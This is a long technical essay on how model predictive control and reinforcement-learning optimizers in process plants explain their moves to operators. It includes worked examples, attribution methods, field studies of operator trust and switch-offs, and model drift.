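Whether an RL optimizer's moves are harder to explain depends on its design. A policy network that turns readings directly into moves is harder to explain than linear MPC, because it contains no list of limits, prices and predicted effects for an engineer to consult. Other RL optimizers predict the results of their moves, and an operator can use those predictions to answer many questions about them. Linear MPC can also be hard to explain. An engineer can check a controller with two handles by hand, but may struggle to find the reason for a move when there are dozens.

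An operator coming on shift might ask a colleague why they made a recent change to the column, what will happen next, and what would change their mind. The same questions make a fair test of an optimizer.

### Solving a small MPC by hand

The first thing an engineer can read from a linear MPC is its gain matrix. This table gives the lasting effect of a one-unit change in each manipulated variable while the others stay still. Suppose the distillation column has these gains, in percentage points of impurity:

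| | Top temperature, +1°C | Reboiler steam, +1 tonne per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity in top product | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Impurity in bottom product | −0.04 | −0.20 |

If the top temperature and steam flow stay unchanged, the model forecasts that the impurity will settle at 0.8% in the top product and 0.9% in the bottom product, against a limit of 1.0% for each. Raising the top temperature by 1°C earns $32 an hour, because more of the feed leaves as the valuable top product, and an extra tonne of steam costs $20. The controller may move the temperature up or down by up to 4°C and the steam by up to 3 tonnes per hour.

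The small economic optimization inside the MPC is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. With ΔT for the change in temperature and ΔF for the change in steam, it is

$$\max\; 32\,\Delta T-20\,\Delta F$$

$$0.10\,\Delta T+0.05\,\Delta F\le 0.2$$

$$-0.04\,\Delta T-0.20\,\Delta F\le 0.1$$

The right-hand sides are the room left under each purity limit. At these prices, a hotter top and less steam both raise profit, and both use up that room. The best point is the corner where both products reach their limits, so we can replace the two inequalities with equations. The first gives ΔT = 2 − 0.5ΔF. Substituting this into the second gives ΔF = −1, so ΔT = 2.5. The controller should raise the top temperature by 2.5°C and cut steam by 1 tonne per hour, which earns an extra $100 an hour.

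The controller raised the temperature and cut steam because the top product was purer than it had to be, and giving up the spare purity increased profit. The top-purity limit stopped the temperature from rising further, and the bottom-purity limit stopped the controller from cutting more steam. Engineers call such limits active. Each active limit has a shadow price, which is the profit gained by relaxing it slightly. Here, allowing another 0.1 points of impurity would be worth $40 an hour in the top product and $20 an hour in the bottom product. A limit that isn't active has a shadow price of zero.

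To show the operator what happens next, the controller can display its planned moves and the predicted path of each purity. If a measured purity leaves its predicted path, the operator has an early sign that the model is wrong.

The third question also has an exact answer. If the operator clamps the temperature rise at 1°C, the clamp and the bottom purity become the active limits. Steam use then falls by only 0.7 tonnes per hour, and the gain shrinks to $46. Prices matter less than one might expect. Lowering the top temperature by a degree would take 0.2 tonnes of extra steam to keep the bottom product within its limit, at a cost of $4, so the controller would do it only if each degree of cooling earned more than $4 an hour.

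### Why dozens of variables are different

*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes the controller on a catalytic cracker at Parkland's refinery in Burnaby, Canada. The controller has 44 inputs, which include both the variables it adjusts and measured disturbances, and 64 controlled variables, so there are 2,816 possible gains. Many are zero, but a single variable can have around 30 nonzero gains. The commercial software spreads this information over many tabs and tables.

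Reading the gains one at a time can also mislead, because each gain holds only if the other handles stay still. According to the column's gain matrix, cutting steam by 1 tonne raises the impurity in the bottom product by 0.2 points. In the solution above, the impurity rises by only 0.1 points because the hotter top offsets half the effect. Most people can follow this interaction with two handles, but hardly anyone could with 40 moving at once.

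Engineers can rearrange the matrix so that the active limits become the inputs, a technique called partial pivoting. On the column, the rearranged matrix would show that allowing 0.1 points more impurity in the top product raises the temperature by 1.1°C and cuts steam by 0.2 tonnes. Elnawawi suggests using the rearranged matrix in operator displays, but it changes whenever a different limit becomes active.

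Elnawawi also works through an invented fault in a controller with three manipulated and four controlled variables. A controlled variable that normally sits at its upper limit, as a cracker's feed rate might, suddenly falls. The engineer finds that the controller has cut the only manipulated variable that affects it. To find out why, the engineer has to trace the cause through two more controlled variables and a second manipulated variable to a third, which someone had clamped at its lower limit. The search covers all seven variables. An engineer who knew the process could skip some of them, but a real controller has many more to check.

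Forgotten clamps of this kind are common at Parkland, and so are instrument problems. For example, one controller estimates the light hydrocarbons left in a column's bottom product and corrects the estimate with readings from a gas analyser. When the analyser goes offline, the operator has to remove the correction by hand. If the operator forgets, the estimate can reach a limit that the real product has not reached, and the controller starts moving other handles in response. A display of active limits would then match the controller's calculation but misrepresent the column. The display would also be misleading when, as Boder warns, a model is missing from the matrix, because the calculation leaves out an effect that the operator can see.

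In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied how operators worked with MPC. They found that the displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed an alternative. Industry contacts told Elnawawi that plants had not adopted the new display as widely as expected.

Nonlinear MPC is even harder to explain, although it too has explicit limits and predictions. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) explains its moves using the nonlinear version of shadow prices, a map of the process's known physical relationships, and an analysis of which variables influenced which over time. In tests on a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process, these explanations were 53% more accurate than those from LIME, a standard method that fits a simple model around a single decision. Leaving out any one of the three sources reduced accuracy by about a third.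 Shadow prices evidently helped explain these moves but were not enough on their own.

### What three RL designs can answer

The simplest design is a policy network alone, which might respond to the current readings with 0.5 tonnes more steam. It may have learned in training that this avoids a flood two hours later, but its output includes neither the flood nor its timing. An engineer can change a reading and see whether the move changes, which partly answers the third question. The engineer can do the same with a price or a limit only if the designers made it an input. Answering "What happens next?" requires a separate simulator.

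Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a second network to estimate the cost of each possible move. For any given plant state, the estimated costs form a bowl-shaped surface, and the software adjusts the policy's proposed move toward lower cost. The researchers tested this on a simulated polymer reactor and describe the correction as interpretable. An engineer could see that the policy's first choice had a high estimated cost and which direction would lower it. But the estimate combines everything into one number, so it doesn't show which limit made the cost high.

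The second design searches over possible actions, as the DeepMind and Trane cooling optimizer did. Luo and colleagues decided against a policy network partly because it would have been hard to build one that satisfied all the plant's constraints. Searching also makes moves easier to explain. Because the optimizer predicts energy use and each constrained reading separately, an engineer can find the rejected actions with lower predicted energy use and see which limit ruled each one out. The engineer can then relax that limit and repeat the search to see whether the move changes.

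The predictions are less detailed than the paths an MPC predicts. For each reading that has a limit, the networks forecast only the highest or lowest value over the next few minutes. They predict energy use as an average over a fixed period. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed period to discounting later rewards because facility managers would find it easier to understand.

The networks' predictions of the plant's total energy use also didn't show how a move saved energy. The optimizer sometimes made the water that cools the chillers colder than the old rules did, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. The engineers worked out where that saving came from. When the optimizer was exploring, part of the reason for a move was to test its effect.

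Predictions also cannot explain why one action is better than another if they do not depend on the action. When Luo and colleagues tested early versions of their networks, they found that the predictions often did not depend on the proposed action at all. The old controller's choices had varied so little that the networks could predict its data well from the weather and the load alone.

The team discovered this by changing one action at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected from experts and past data. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by the average error.

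The third design, which Imubit uses, trains a policy on a neural model of the process and keeps that model for displays. *Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), a patent assigned to Imubit, describes the training. The policy and the process model alternate for many steps, and the software adjusts the policy according to the values the model predicted.

Running the policy and the model forward from the current state gives a projected path. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes screens with projected moves and predicted trajectories, much like an MPC's. According to Imubit's *Software from the Leaders in Closed Loop AI Optimization*, the company varies limits and prices during training, and users can run what-if scenarios and see which constraints prevent further optimization. An engineer should therefore be able to change a limit or a price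 and see what the policy would do.

The explanation for a reinforcement-learning policy's move is weaker than the explanation for an MPC's. In the MPC's linear program, an active limit with a positive shadow price is demonstrably holding back profit. A policy network does not solve an optimization when it picks a move, so a variable may be close to its limit without being the reason for the move. An engineer can check by relaxing the limit in the simulator, and if the move stays the same, that limit was not the reason. The projected path also comes from the model on which the policy was trained. If that model is wrong about flooding, the policy may cause a flood that the display will not show in advance.

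Imubit also uses large numbers of simulations, described in its *Neural Prediction Models*, to show engineers the relationships that its process model has learned. Imubit's *An Optimizing Brain For Your Plant* (2024) promises that engineers and operators can observe and understand the decision-making process. But these relationships come from the process model, and a separate network, the policy, chooses the moves.

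A neural process model cannot be reduced to a single gain matrix, even when the optimizer does not use RL. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner describe a neural optimizer from the company oPRO.ai that searches for the best moves without RL. They concede that operators see its model as a black box. For each pair of variables, their software therefore draws a family of response curves, one for each set of operating conditions, where a linear MPC would have a single curve. In a simulated reactor, one gain varied more than tenfold with conditions. Engineers can check whether each curve goes in the right direction, but an operator has to know which curve applies under current conditions.

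| Design | Why this move? | What happens next? | What would change the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MPC | Active limits and prices | Predicted paths | Solve again with new limits or prices |
| Policy network alone | Only which readings influenced it | No answer without a simulator | Try other readings; limits and prices only if they are inputs |
| Search over actions | Predicted cost, and the limits that ruled out cheaper actions | Predicted cost and extreme values over a short period | Search again with new limits |
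| Policy with a neural process model | Partly, by testing which limits affect the move | Projected paths | Simulate again with new limits or prices |

### Dividing a move among the readings

When engineers have only a policy network, they often turn to attribution, which estimates how much each reading influenced a move. Suppose a policy decides how much extra steam to send to the column's reboiler, in hundreds of kilograms per hour:

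$$f(x,z)=x+z+xz$$

Here x is how far the bottom impurity is above normal, in tenths of a percentage point, and z is the extra feed in tonnes per hour. Tonight x is 2 and z is 1, so the policy adds 5 units, or 500 kg per hour. A real network is too complicated to write out like this, but an engineer can apply the same three methods to it.

Input perturbation changes a reading and records how the move changes. If the impurity returned to normal, the policy would add 100 kg, or 400 kg less. If the feed returned to normal, it would add 200 kg, or 300 kg less. By this measure, the impurity matters more.

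Gradient sensitivity measures the effect of a very small change. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=1+z=2,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=1+x=3$$

This method ranks the feed first, but the ranking depends on the units. If the engineer measured feed in hundreds of kilograms, its slope would be 0.3 and the impurity would come first. Analysts therefore usually put all readings on a common scale.

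SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It switches the readings from their reference values to their current values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. With two readings there are two orders, so the impurity's share is

$$\phi_x=\tfrac12\big\{[f(2,0)-f(0,0)]+[f(2,1)-f(0,1)]\big\}=\tfrac12(2+4)=3$$

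The feed gets the other 2 units, so the display would attribute 300 kg to the impurity and 200 kg to the feed. The shares always add up to the difference between the move and the reference move.

The shares also depend on the reference. Suppose the column has been running at tonight's higher feed rate for weeks, and an engineer makes that rate the new reference. The feed's share then drops from 200 kg to zero and the impurity's rises to 400 kg, although neither the policy nor the move has changed.

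### The compressed-air study

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied all three methods to one policy for a tool factory's compressed-air system. The system had three 30-kilowatt compressors, two variable-speed and one fixed-speed. They built a simulator from about two weeks of factory measurements and trained the policy in it. The policy took the air pressure, each compressor's state and a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds as inputs, and set the compressors' output. They also tried a simpler version with one compressor.

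They first held the pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and varied the forecast demand. At the lower pressures, the policy raised output as demand rose. With three compressors, output rose in steps as the policy brought in more machines, much as it would under a conventional controller. An operator could probably recognize this pattern.

They then averaged the gradients over 800 randomly generated states and calculated SHAP values for 120 more. Pressure had the most influence in every version, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. Low pressure and high expected demand raised output, which makes physical sense.

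The two methods ranked the inputs differently for one version, which had three compressors and a three-step forecast. SHAP gave the state of one compressor more weight than the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast higher. Bezold and colleagues also found that switching off the fixed-speed compressor tended to lower the policy's total output, which seems backwards. They suggest a possible reason but advise caution about it, so an operator would still lack a clear explanation.

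On one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed controller, mainly by keeping the average pressure lower. The policy ran only in simulation, though with real demand data. Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days for later work.

For comparison, they also calculated SHAP values for a policy after only five rounds of training. The state of one compressor ranked as the most important reading, ahead of pressure. This is a good use of attribution, because an engineer could see that a policy has learned something implausible before anyone connects it to a plant.

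It is harder to explain a particular move to an operator. Bezold and colleagues say that gradients are better suited to ranking inputs than to explaining individual decisions in detail. Their SHAP charts do break down single decisions, but they first combine the outputs of all the compressors into one total. The charts therefore could not show an operator why the second compressor had started when the first had capacity to spare.

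Attribution describes how the policy responds near one state, and the policy may respond differently a few degrees away. It also describes the policy, not the plant. If 200 kg of extra steam would have been enough on the example column, SHAP would still divide the policy's 500 kg into 300 and 200. The operator may want to know whether the extra steam will flood the column, which the chart doesn't predict. Active limits and predicted paths would be more useful, provided the model behind them is right.

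### Explanations in words

Several recent methods use language models to make this kind of output easier to read, but the explanation can still be thin. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), a language model received the rules and importance scores extracted from a pendulum controller and replied that the controller based its decisions mainly on the pendulum's angular velocity. That answer is still an attribution, and it doesn't explain what the controller's actions were meant to achieve.

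*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the questions an operator would ask. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model chooses a suitable analysis. The system can calculate SHAP-type attributions, or run a simulator forward to see which parts of the reward improve and when. It can also simulate alternatives. For example, if the user asks for more conservative control, the system smooths the policy's moves and compares the results. If the user asks "why don't we use an on-off controller instead?", a language model writes that controller as code and the system simulates it.

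The researchers tested this on a simulated process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. When an operator changes the target level of a lower tank, the level can at first move in the wrong direction, which might lead the operator to switch the optimizer off. The system simulated the opposite action and found that it reduced the initial error in one tank, worsened it in the other, and made control worse overall. This answers "why this move?" because it compares the move with the one the operator would have preferred.

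The best language model, given a few examples in its instructions, chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure measures how well it understood the questions, not whether the explanations were true or useful. Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and did not test them on operators. They acknowledge that a real plant may not have the simulator that their forward projections need. If the policy was trained on a neural process model, the plant would already have a simulator, with whatever errors that model contains.

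Language models explain decisions better when another method works out the reasons first. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) deals with scheduling software rather than process control, but scheduling also involves many interacting constraints. Language models on their own tended to give incorrect or uninformative explanations, so the researchers used constraint reasoning to extract the relevant constraints and the links between them, and used the language model only to put these into words. The same approach should suit linear MPC and optimizers that search over actions, since both have explicit constraints to extract, whereas a policy network alone does not.

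Another option is to use RL without putting a policy network in charge of the plant. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) start from the written recipes and simple linear controllers that many chemical plants already use, and let RL adjust only their parameters. Operators can still read the recipe to see which step comes next and what triggers it. But if RL has changed a temperature from 80°C to 83°C, they can't tell from the recipe why 83°C is better.

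## Do operators switch off what they cannot explain?

Operators probably do switch off some optimizers because they can't explain the moves, but nobody seems to have measured how often. In the closest field study, railway signallers with a poorer understanding of their automation intervened in it more, though they rarely turned it off. Experiments in other jobs have had mixed results. Explanations made factory inspectors less likely to overrule correct advice, but staff at a fashion company were more willing to accept advice from a model they could not interpret than from one they could.

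Many engineers take it for granted that operators will switch off what they cannot explain. "An operator who does not trust a system will disable it," according to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026). In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) chose a transparent method for a supercomputer's cooling plant partly because they expected operators to be reluctant to trust an opaque one. Neither work tests the assumption. Smuts's remark about the "weird move" is similar, but a move can seem weird for at least four reasons.

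### What makes a move weird?

Suppose an RL optimizer sends more steam to the distillation column, although both products are well within their limits. The move is unexplained if the operator can find no reason for it on the screen. It is unfamiliar if operators on this column have always changed the top temperature first. It looks wrong if the operator thinks the column is already close to flooding. It creates extra work if it sets off a pressure alarm that the operator has to keep acknowledging.

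One move can have all four faults, but each predicts a different pattern of switch-offs.

| The move is... | When operators would switch off an RL optimizer | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | At any time, and more often with a policy network alone than with a search over actions | A display of reasons |
| Unfamiliar | In the first weeks, and again after retraining | Time, or a policy that starts close to the operators' own practice |
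| Apparently wrong | Whenever it contradicts what the operator believes about the process, even after years | Evidence that the move is right, or a correction if it isn't |
| Extra work | On busy shifts, and after repeated alarms or manual corrections | Fewer alarms and corrections |

Unfamiliarity is the explanation that best fits the phone calls at Yokkaichi. Operators called to ask about stopping the optimizer when its way of moving the valves was still new to them, even after six months of advisory use, and they later became comfortable with it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that its moves had become easier to explain.

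Lademann and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar operating pattern could reduce operators' acceptance of an RL optimizer even if it performs well, and that explaining its individual actions is not enough. On their heating network, for example, an operator might accept the reasons for charging the heat store at noon and discharging it at one o'clock, but still wonder why the optimizer keeps switching back and forth. Comparing a whole day under RL with a day under the old rules might help more than explaining each move. Lademann and colleagues did not test their argument on operators.

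Explanations can also lead operators to switch a controller off more often, and sometimes that is the right outcome. Boder writes that when operators question a move, the controller may be right and the operators may need training, or the controller may lack some of their know-how, such as which constraint to relieve first. If the controller is right, a clear explanation should reassure the operators. If it lacks their know-how, the explanation should reveal the mistake, and a sensible operator would then intervene sooner.

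Operators can themselves cause the moves that look wrong to them. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two manipulated variables. Clamping one controlled variable shifts the most profitable operating point so far that the best move for one of the manipulated variables changes direction. On a real unit, the controller might start cutting the feed or using more steam. An operator who had set the clamp on an earlier shift, or had never heard about it, would think the controller was wasting money.

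### What operators need to see from MPC

Guerlain and colleagues analyzed what operators have to do when they monitor an MPC controller, diagnose a problem and adjust the limits. They found that MPC's number tables, which ran over several pages, supported none of these tasks well. Their replacement, the MPC elucidator, presented the information graphically and organized the screens around the operator's work. They concluded that good interface design can improve understanding of how the automation works. This design case study is better evidence of what operators lack than of how long a better display would keep MPC on.

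Nearly twenty years later, Elnawawi and colleagues found that the same human-factors problems were still common in industrial MPC. Companies kept using MPC throughout, so poor explanations are evidently not enough to make all operators abandon it.

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the controller is taking the process and highlighting the limits that keep a variable off its target. They also suggest discussing simple examples of moves that are surprising but correct. They expect operators who understand MPC to keep it running and to notice when it is underperforming. They also worry about operators who hand all responsibility to the controller and then blame it for every problem in the plant. Such operators may leave the controller on without understanding it.

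These are practitioners' judgements, and Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) note that few studies have tried to quantify the difficulties operators have with model predictive control (MPC). Their paper, *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, describes a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, ordinary control loops, an MPC above them and screens like those of a distributed control system. The software records every keystroke and mouse click, and researchers can add eye trackers. They can also introduce disturbances and equipment failures, during which an MPC's moves may be completely inappropriate. An experiment on this simulator could therefore separate justified switch-offs from mistaken ones, which is rarely possible with plant records.

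### Railway signallers who intervene

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson watched experienced staff at work in four British signalling centres for *Understanding Is Key* (2018). The centres use Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers can turn it off, disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before it does.

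The researchers observed 21 signallers for 90 minutes each, three of them twice, and every five seconds recorded what the signaller was doing. All had used ARS for at least five years. On average they spent 9% of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about the automation.

Balfe and colleagues compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened often. All had worked at the same workstation, to allow for differences in traffic. Those who intervened less agreed more with "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does", and were less likely to call ARS unpredictable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought ARS was, although laboratory studies had usually found competence and reliability to matter most.

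This is the best evidence that understanding affects how people use automation in a real control room, but it is weak. The researchers found nine differences between groups, but they compared the groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, so about three differences would be expected by chance. The signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The effect may also run the other way, with people feeling that they understand the automation because they leave it alone. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation when trains were running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, which a stable level of understanding can't explain.

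Like plant operators, the signallers are trained, work shifts, and answer for the result. But ARS follows a timetable and written rules. A signaller can also usually see within minutes whether it has sent the wrong train first, while a plant operator may wait hours for a purity analysis.

The study also gives the opposite view some support. Most signallers thought ARS was less competent than they were and performed badly during disruption. Yet the signaller had chosen not to use it in only one of the 24 observations. Earlier research found that signallers rarely turned it off entirely, and mostly did so during extreme disruption. If RL optimizers follow this pattern, operators who understand them poorly would mostly clamp or drop variables, and a count of master-switch operations would not include these actions.

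### After the algorithm makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to follow an algorithm even when their own judgement is worse. It often develops after they see the algorithm make a mistake. In the laboratory work that Balfe and colleagues review, small errors could greatly reduce trust even when they did not harm the result. Trust fell furthest among people who had expected the most from the automation. A vendor who promises operators a nearly perfect optimizer may therefore make them more likely to switch it off after an error.

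In some of these experiments, explaining why the automation might err helped participants keep trusting and using it after it made errors. Such an explanation is easier to give than a reason for every move. An engineer might not know why the optimizer has just added half a tonne of steam, but could still tell operators that it does badly when the gas analyser is offline.

The laboratory task closest to process control is a simulated pasteurization plant, which participants can run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation. But during faults that they could not manage by hand, they used the automation even though it was unreliable. Participants in this kind of research are often students with little experience of the process, and their mistakes don't spoil any real product.

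People also seem more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. This could make operators more willing to use RL optimizers, because most plants already let them change limits and drop variables. But these changes also restrict the optimizer. The operators at Boder's refinery kept making adjustments until the optimizer had nothing left to do, whereas participants in a forecasting experiment may be content with a small adjustment.

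### Workers who overrule advice

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran the clearest test of how an AI's opacity affects industrial workers. They recruited every available worker on one shift at a Siemens factory, which the number of images suggests was 48 people. Each worker inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. Everyone saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the AI had located the possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heat map could account for a difference between them.

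| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled correct AI predictions | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Overruled wrong AI predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heat map, the factory workers rejected fewer correct predictions and caught more of the wrong ones, and they took no longer over each picture. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The heat map again made people less likely to reject correct predictions, but they also caught fewer of the wrong ones.

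This supports the claim that people reject more good advice when they can't see the reason for it. But nobody in the experiment could switch the AI off. The heat map also told inspectors where to look, which would have helped even if they had fully trusted the AI. And an inspector, who spends about five seconds on a picture, can check the explanation at once by looking at the highlighted spot for a missing component, whereas an operator can't check a neural network's forecast of flooding by looking at the column.

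DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) gave employees at a large fashion company recommendations from either an interpretable or an uninterpretable model, and employees accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, that advice was harder to question. People who can see how a model works can find something in it to disagree with, and their objections may be wrong. Operators might do the same with an optimizer that displays its reasons, particularly if they have firm views about the column. Unlike operators, though, these employees had no running process that could go wrong while they thought about the advice.

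Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when they were incorrect. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who score sleep recordings gave a black-box AI an average trust rating of 7.3 and a transparent one 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own scoring at 8.4. The paper reports strong signs of misplaced trust. A plant that judged its explanations only by whether switch-offs fell could make the same mistake, because persuasive explanations of bad moves would also reduce switch-offs.

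### Explanations in the control room

Tests in control rooms are much rarer. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone could consult written procedures on screen. One group also had a box that identified the probable cause of a fault, showed the relevant steps of the procedure and suggested a value for the controller.

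RL supplied the exact value, while a separate model built from expert knowledge supplied an acceptable range. If the RL value fell outside that range, participants saw only the range. This might reassure operators of a real plant, because they would never see an RL value that contradicts a model engineers can inspect.

Abbas and colleagues report that the AI support reduced perceived workload and improved participants' situational awareness. Participants who departed further from the AI's suggested values also tended to have worse outcomes. But the experiment compared AI support with no AI support, rather than explained suggestions with unexplained ones, so the benefit could have come entirely from having less to work out. Participants also entered every change themselves, in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, whereas an operator on a twelve-hour shift with a closed-loop optimizer has to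 decide whether to stop changes the optimizer is already making.

No experiment published since 2024 seems to have compared working operators who received explanations of a closed-loop optimizer with others who did not.

The coal plant at Baldwin had an explanation display in daily use almost twenty years earlier. According to James and colleagues, a section of the combustion optimizer's home page titled "What's Going on Now and Why" listed the settings the optimizer had just moved and how far it had moved each one. The section also showed the weight the optimizer was giving each objective, next to small trend charts of values such as power output, heat rate and NOx. On another screen, a user could select a change in a variable and get a ranked bar chart of the inputs that had caused it according to the neural models, much like the output of today's attribution methods.

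The soot-blowing optimizer could display plainer reasons because it used written rules to choose which part of the boiler to clean. In one example, the screen showed that a rule had suspended cleaning in the furnace because the gas leaving it was too cool, which an operator can check against a thermometer.

The combustion optimizer's display would have been least helpful when the optimizer was experimenting. It sometimes moved one damper at a time to see whether NOx fell, then kept the change or tried the other direction. Operators could not have told from the objectives on the screen why it had chosen that damper.

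Operators at Baldwin left the combustion optimizer on for a growing share of the time, and the screen may have contributed. But NeuCo was also improving the optimizer over those years, and no boiler ran it without the screen for comparison, so the screen's effect can't be isolated.

### The case for reliability and less work

One view is that operators will leave an RL optimizer on even if they can't explain what it does. Most drivers can't explain how an automatic gearbox chooses a gear, but they use it because it nearly always works, it saves effort, and they can override it. On this view, effort spent on explanations would be better spent on sensors, constraints and alarms.

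Much in the plant record supports this view. Operators at Yokkaichi kept a neural policy that had taken over a tedious job, and at American coal plants staffing seemed to matter more than opacity. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers at work, describes trust as part of a wider "trust architecture" that keeps the system dependable through everyday troubles. For a plant operator, that could include being able to reach an engineer by phone.

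But the gearbox comparison leaves out predictability. A driver knows roughly when the car will change gear and notices immediately if it changes badly. An RL optimizer may respond to fifty readings and the past hour's history, and its mistakes may take hours to show up in the product. Until then the operator can judge only the move itself. Explanations should therefore matter more on a slow distillation column than on a cooling plant, where the temperature shows within minutes whether a move has worked.

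Opacity and workload may also combine to make operators switch an optimizer off. An unexplained move makes the operator doubt the optimizer, and a small doubt could be enough when switching it off adds almost no work, as on a column with a good MPC underneath. Opacity would then be a bigger problem for RL optimizers that sit above working MPC than the deployments so far suggest.

### How to test the two views

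Both views predict that operators will keep an optimizer that is reliable, clear and labour-saving. They disagree about one that is reliable and labour-saving but opaque. A company could test this by running the same RL optimizer, with the same moves, behind three displays:

- the current set points and whether the optimizer is on;
- the same information plus the predicted path of each important variable;
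- all of that plus the limits and prices behind the move, and what would change it.

If operators switch off what they can't explain, the third display should produce the fewest switch-offs, and most of the reduction should be in switch-offs that interrupt good moves. If the second display does just as well, operators mainly need to know what will happen next. If all three displays give the same result, and switch-offs follow alarms, sensor failures and manual corrections, reliability and workload matter more than explanation.

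The company should assign displays to whole crews, because operators on one shift would soon look at each other's screens. If one display halved the switch-off rate, detecting the difference would take about 66 independent switch-offs, by the approximation used earlier to compare RL with MPC. Several switch-offs by one crew aren't independent, so the trial would need more than 66, probably across several plants.

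Existing logs could give a rougher answer with less work. Engineers could mix moves that came just before switch-offs with ordinary moves from the same optimizer and show them to experienced operators from a similar unit, without revealing which were which. The operators would say whether they could explain each move, whether they would have made it themselves and whether it looked harmful. The engineers would also record the number of alarms and manual entries in the hour before each move. If the operators could not explain 60% of the moves before switch-offs, that would be evidence against opaque optimizers only if they could explain more of the ordinary moves.

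## Does retraining on plant data prevent switch-off?

Retraining can keep an optimizer accurate as the plant changes, which should remove one common reason for switching it off. But no published comparison shows that operators leave a retrained optimizer on for longer. Retraining also changes how the optimizer behaves. And while operators keep the optimizer off, it misses data it could have learned from.

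### How drift shows itself

Suppose the trays of the distillation column slowly foul, so that an extra tonne of steam per hour lowers the bottom impurity by 0.001 instead of 0.002. A linear MPC still uses the old figure. To bring the impurity from 0.014 to 0.010, it adds 2 tonnes per hour, but the impurity falls only to 0.012. The controller corrects its forecast with the new measurement and adds another tonne, which lowers the impurity to 0.011. Repeated corrections eventually bring the impurity to the target, but slowly.

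An error in the other direction is worse. If steam has become twice as effective as the model assumes, the same 2 tonnes lower the impurity to 0.006. The controller then removes the steam and the impurity returns to 0.014. With no penalty on movement, the impurity would keep swinging between the two values. In both cases, the engineer can tell that the model is wrong from the gap between predicted and measured impurity.

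Growing error is also a warning sign in a neural process model. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) explains that the error tends to grow because the training data often cover too short a period to include the drift, or because measurement noise hides it. A neural network is harder to fix than a linear model, in which an engineer can correct a single gain. The numbers inside the network have no such physical meaning, so it needs new data.

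A fixed policy makes no predictions that engineers could check for signs of deterioration, but they can monitor its rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a statistical test that detects a deteriorating policy from its rewards alone, without a model of the process. On simulated control problems, the test was often far more sensitive than standard tests. In a plant, though, the reward also falls when steam becomes more expensive or the feed gets worse, so engineers would have to allow for those changes. If the policy comes with a process model, as Imubit's does, they can also compare that model's predictions with the plant's actual behavior.

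### Nightly and daily retraining

The neural optimizer at Baldwin retrained itself. According to James and colleagues, NeuCo's software kept competing pools of models and chose "committees" of those that best matched the latest operating data. They warn that without recalibration, the initial models can become obsolete within weeks.

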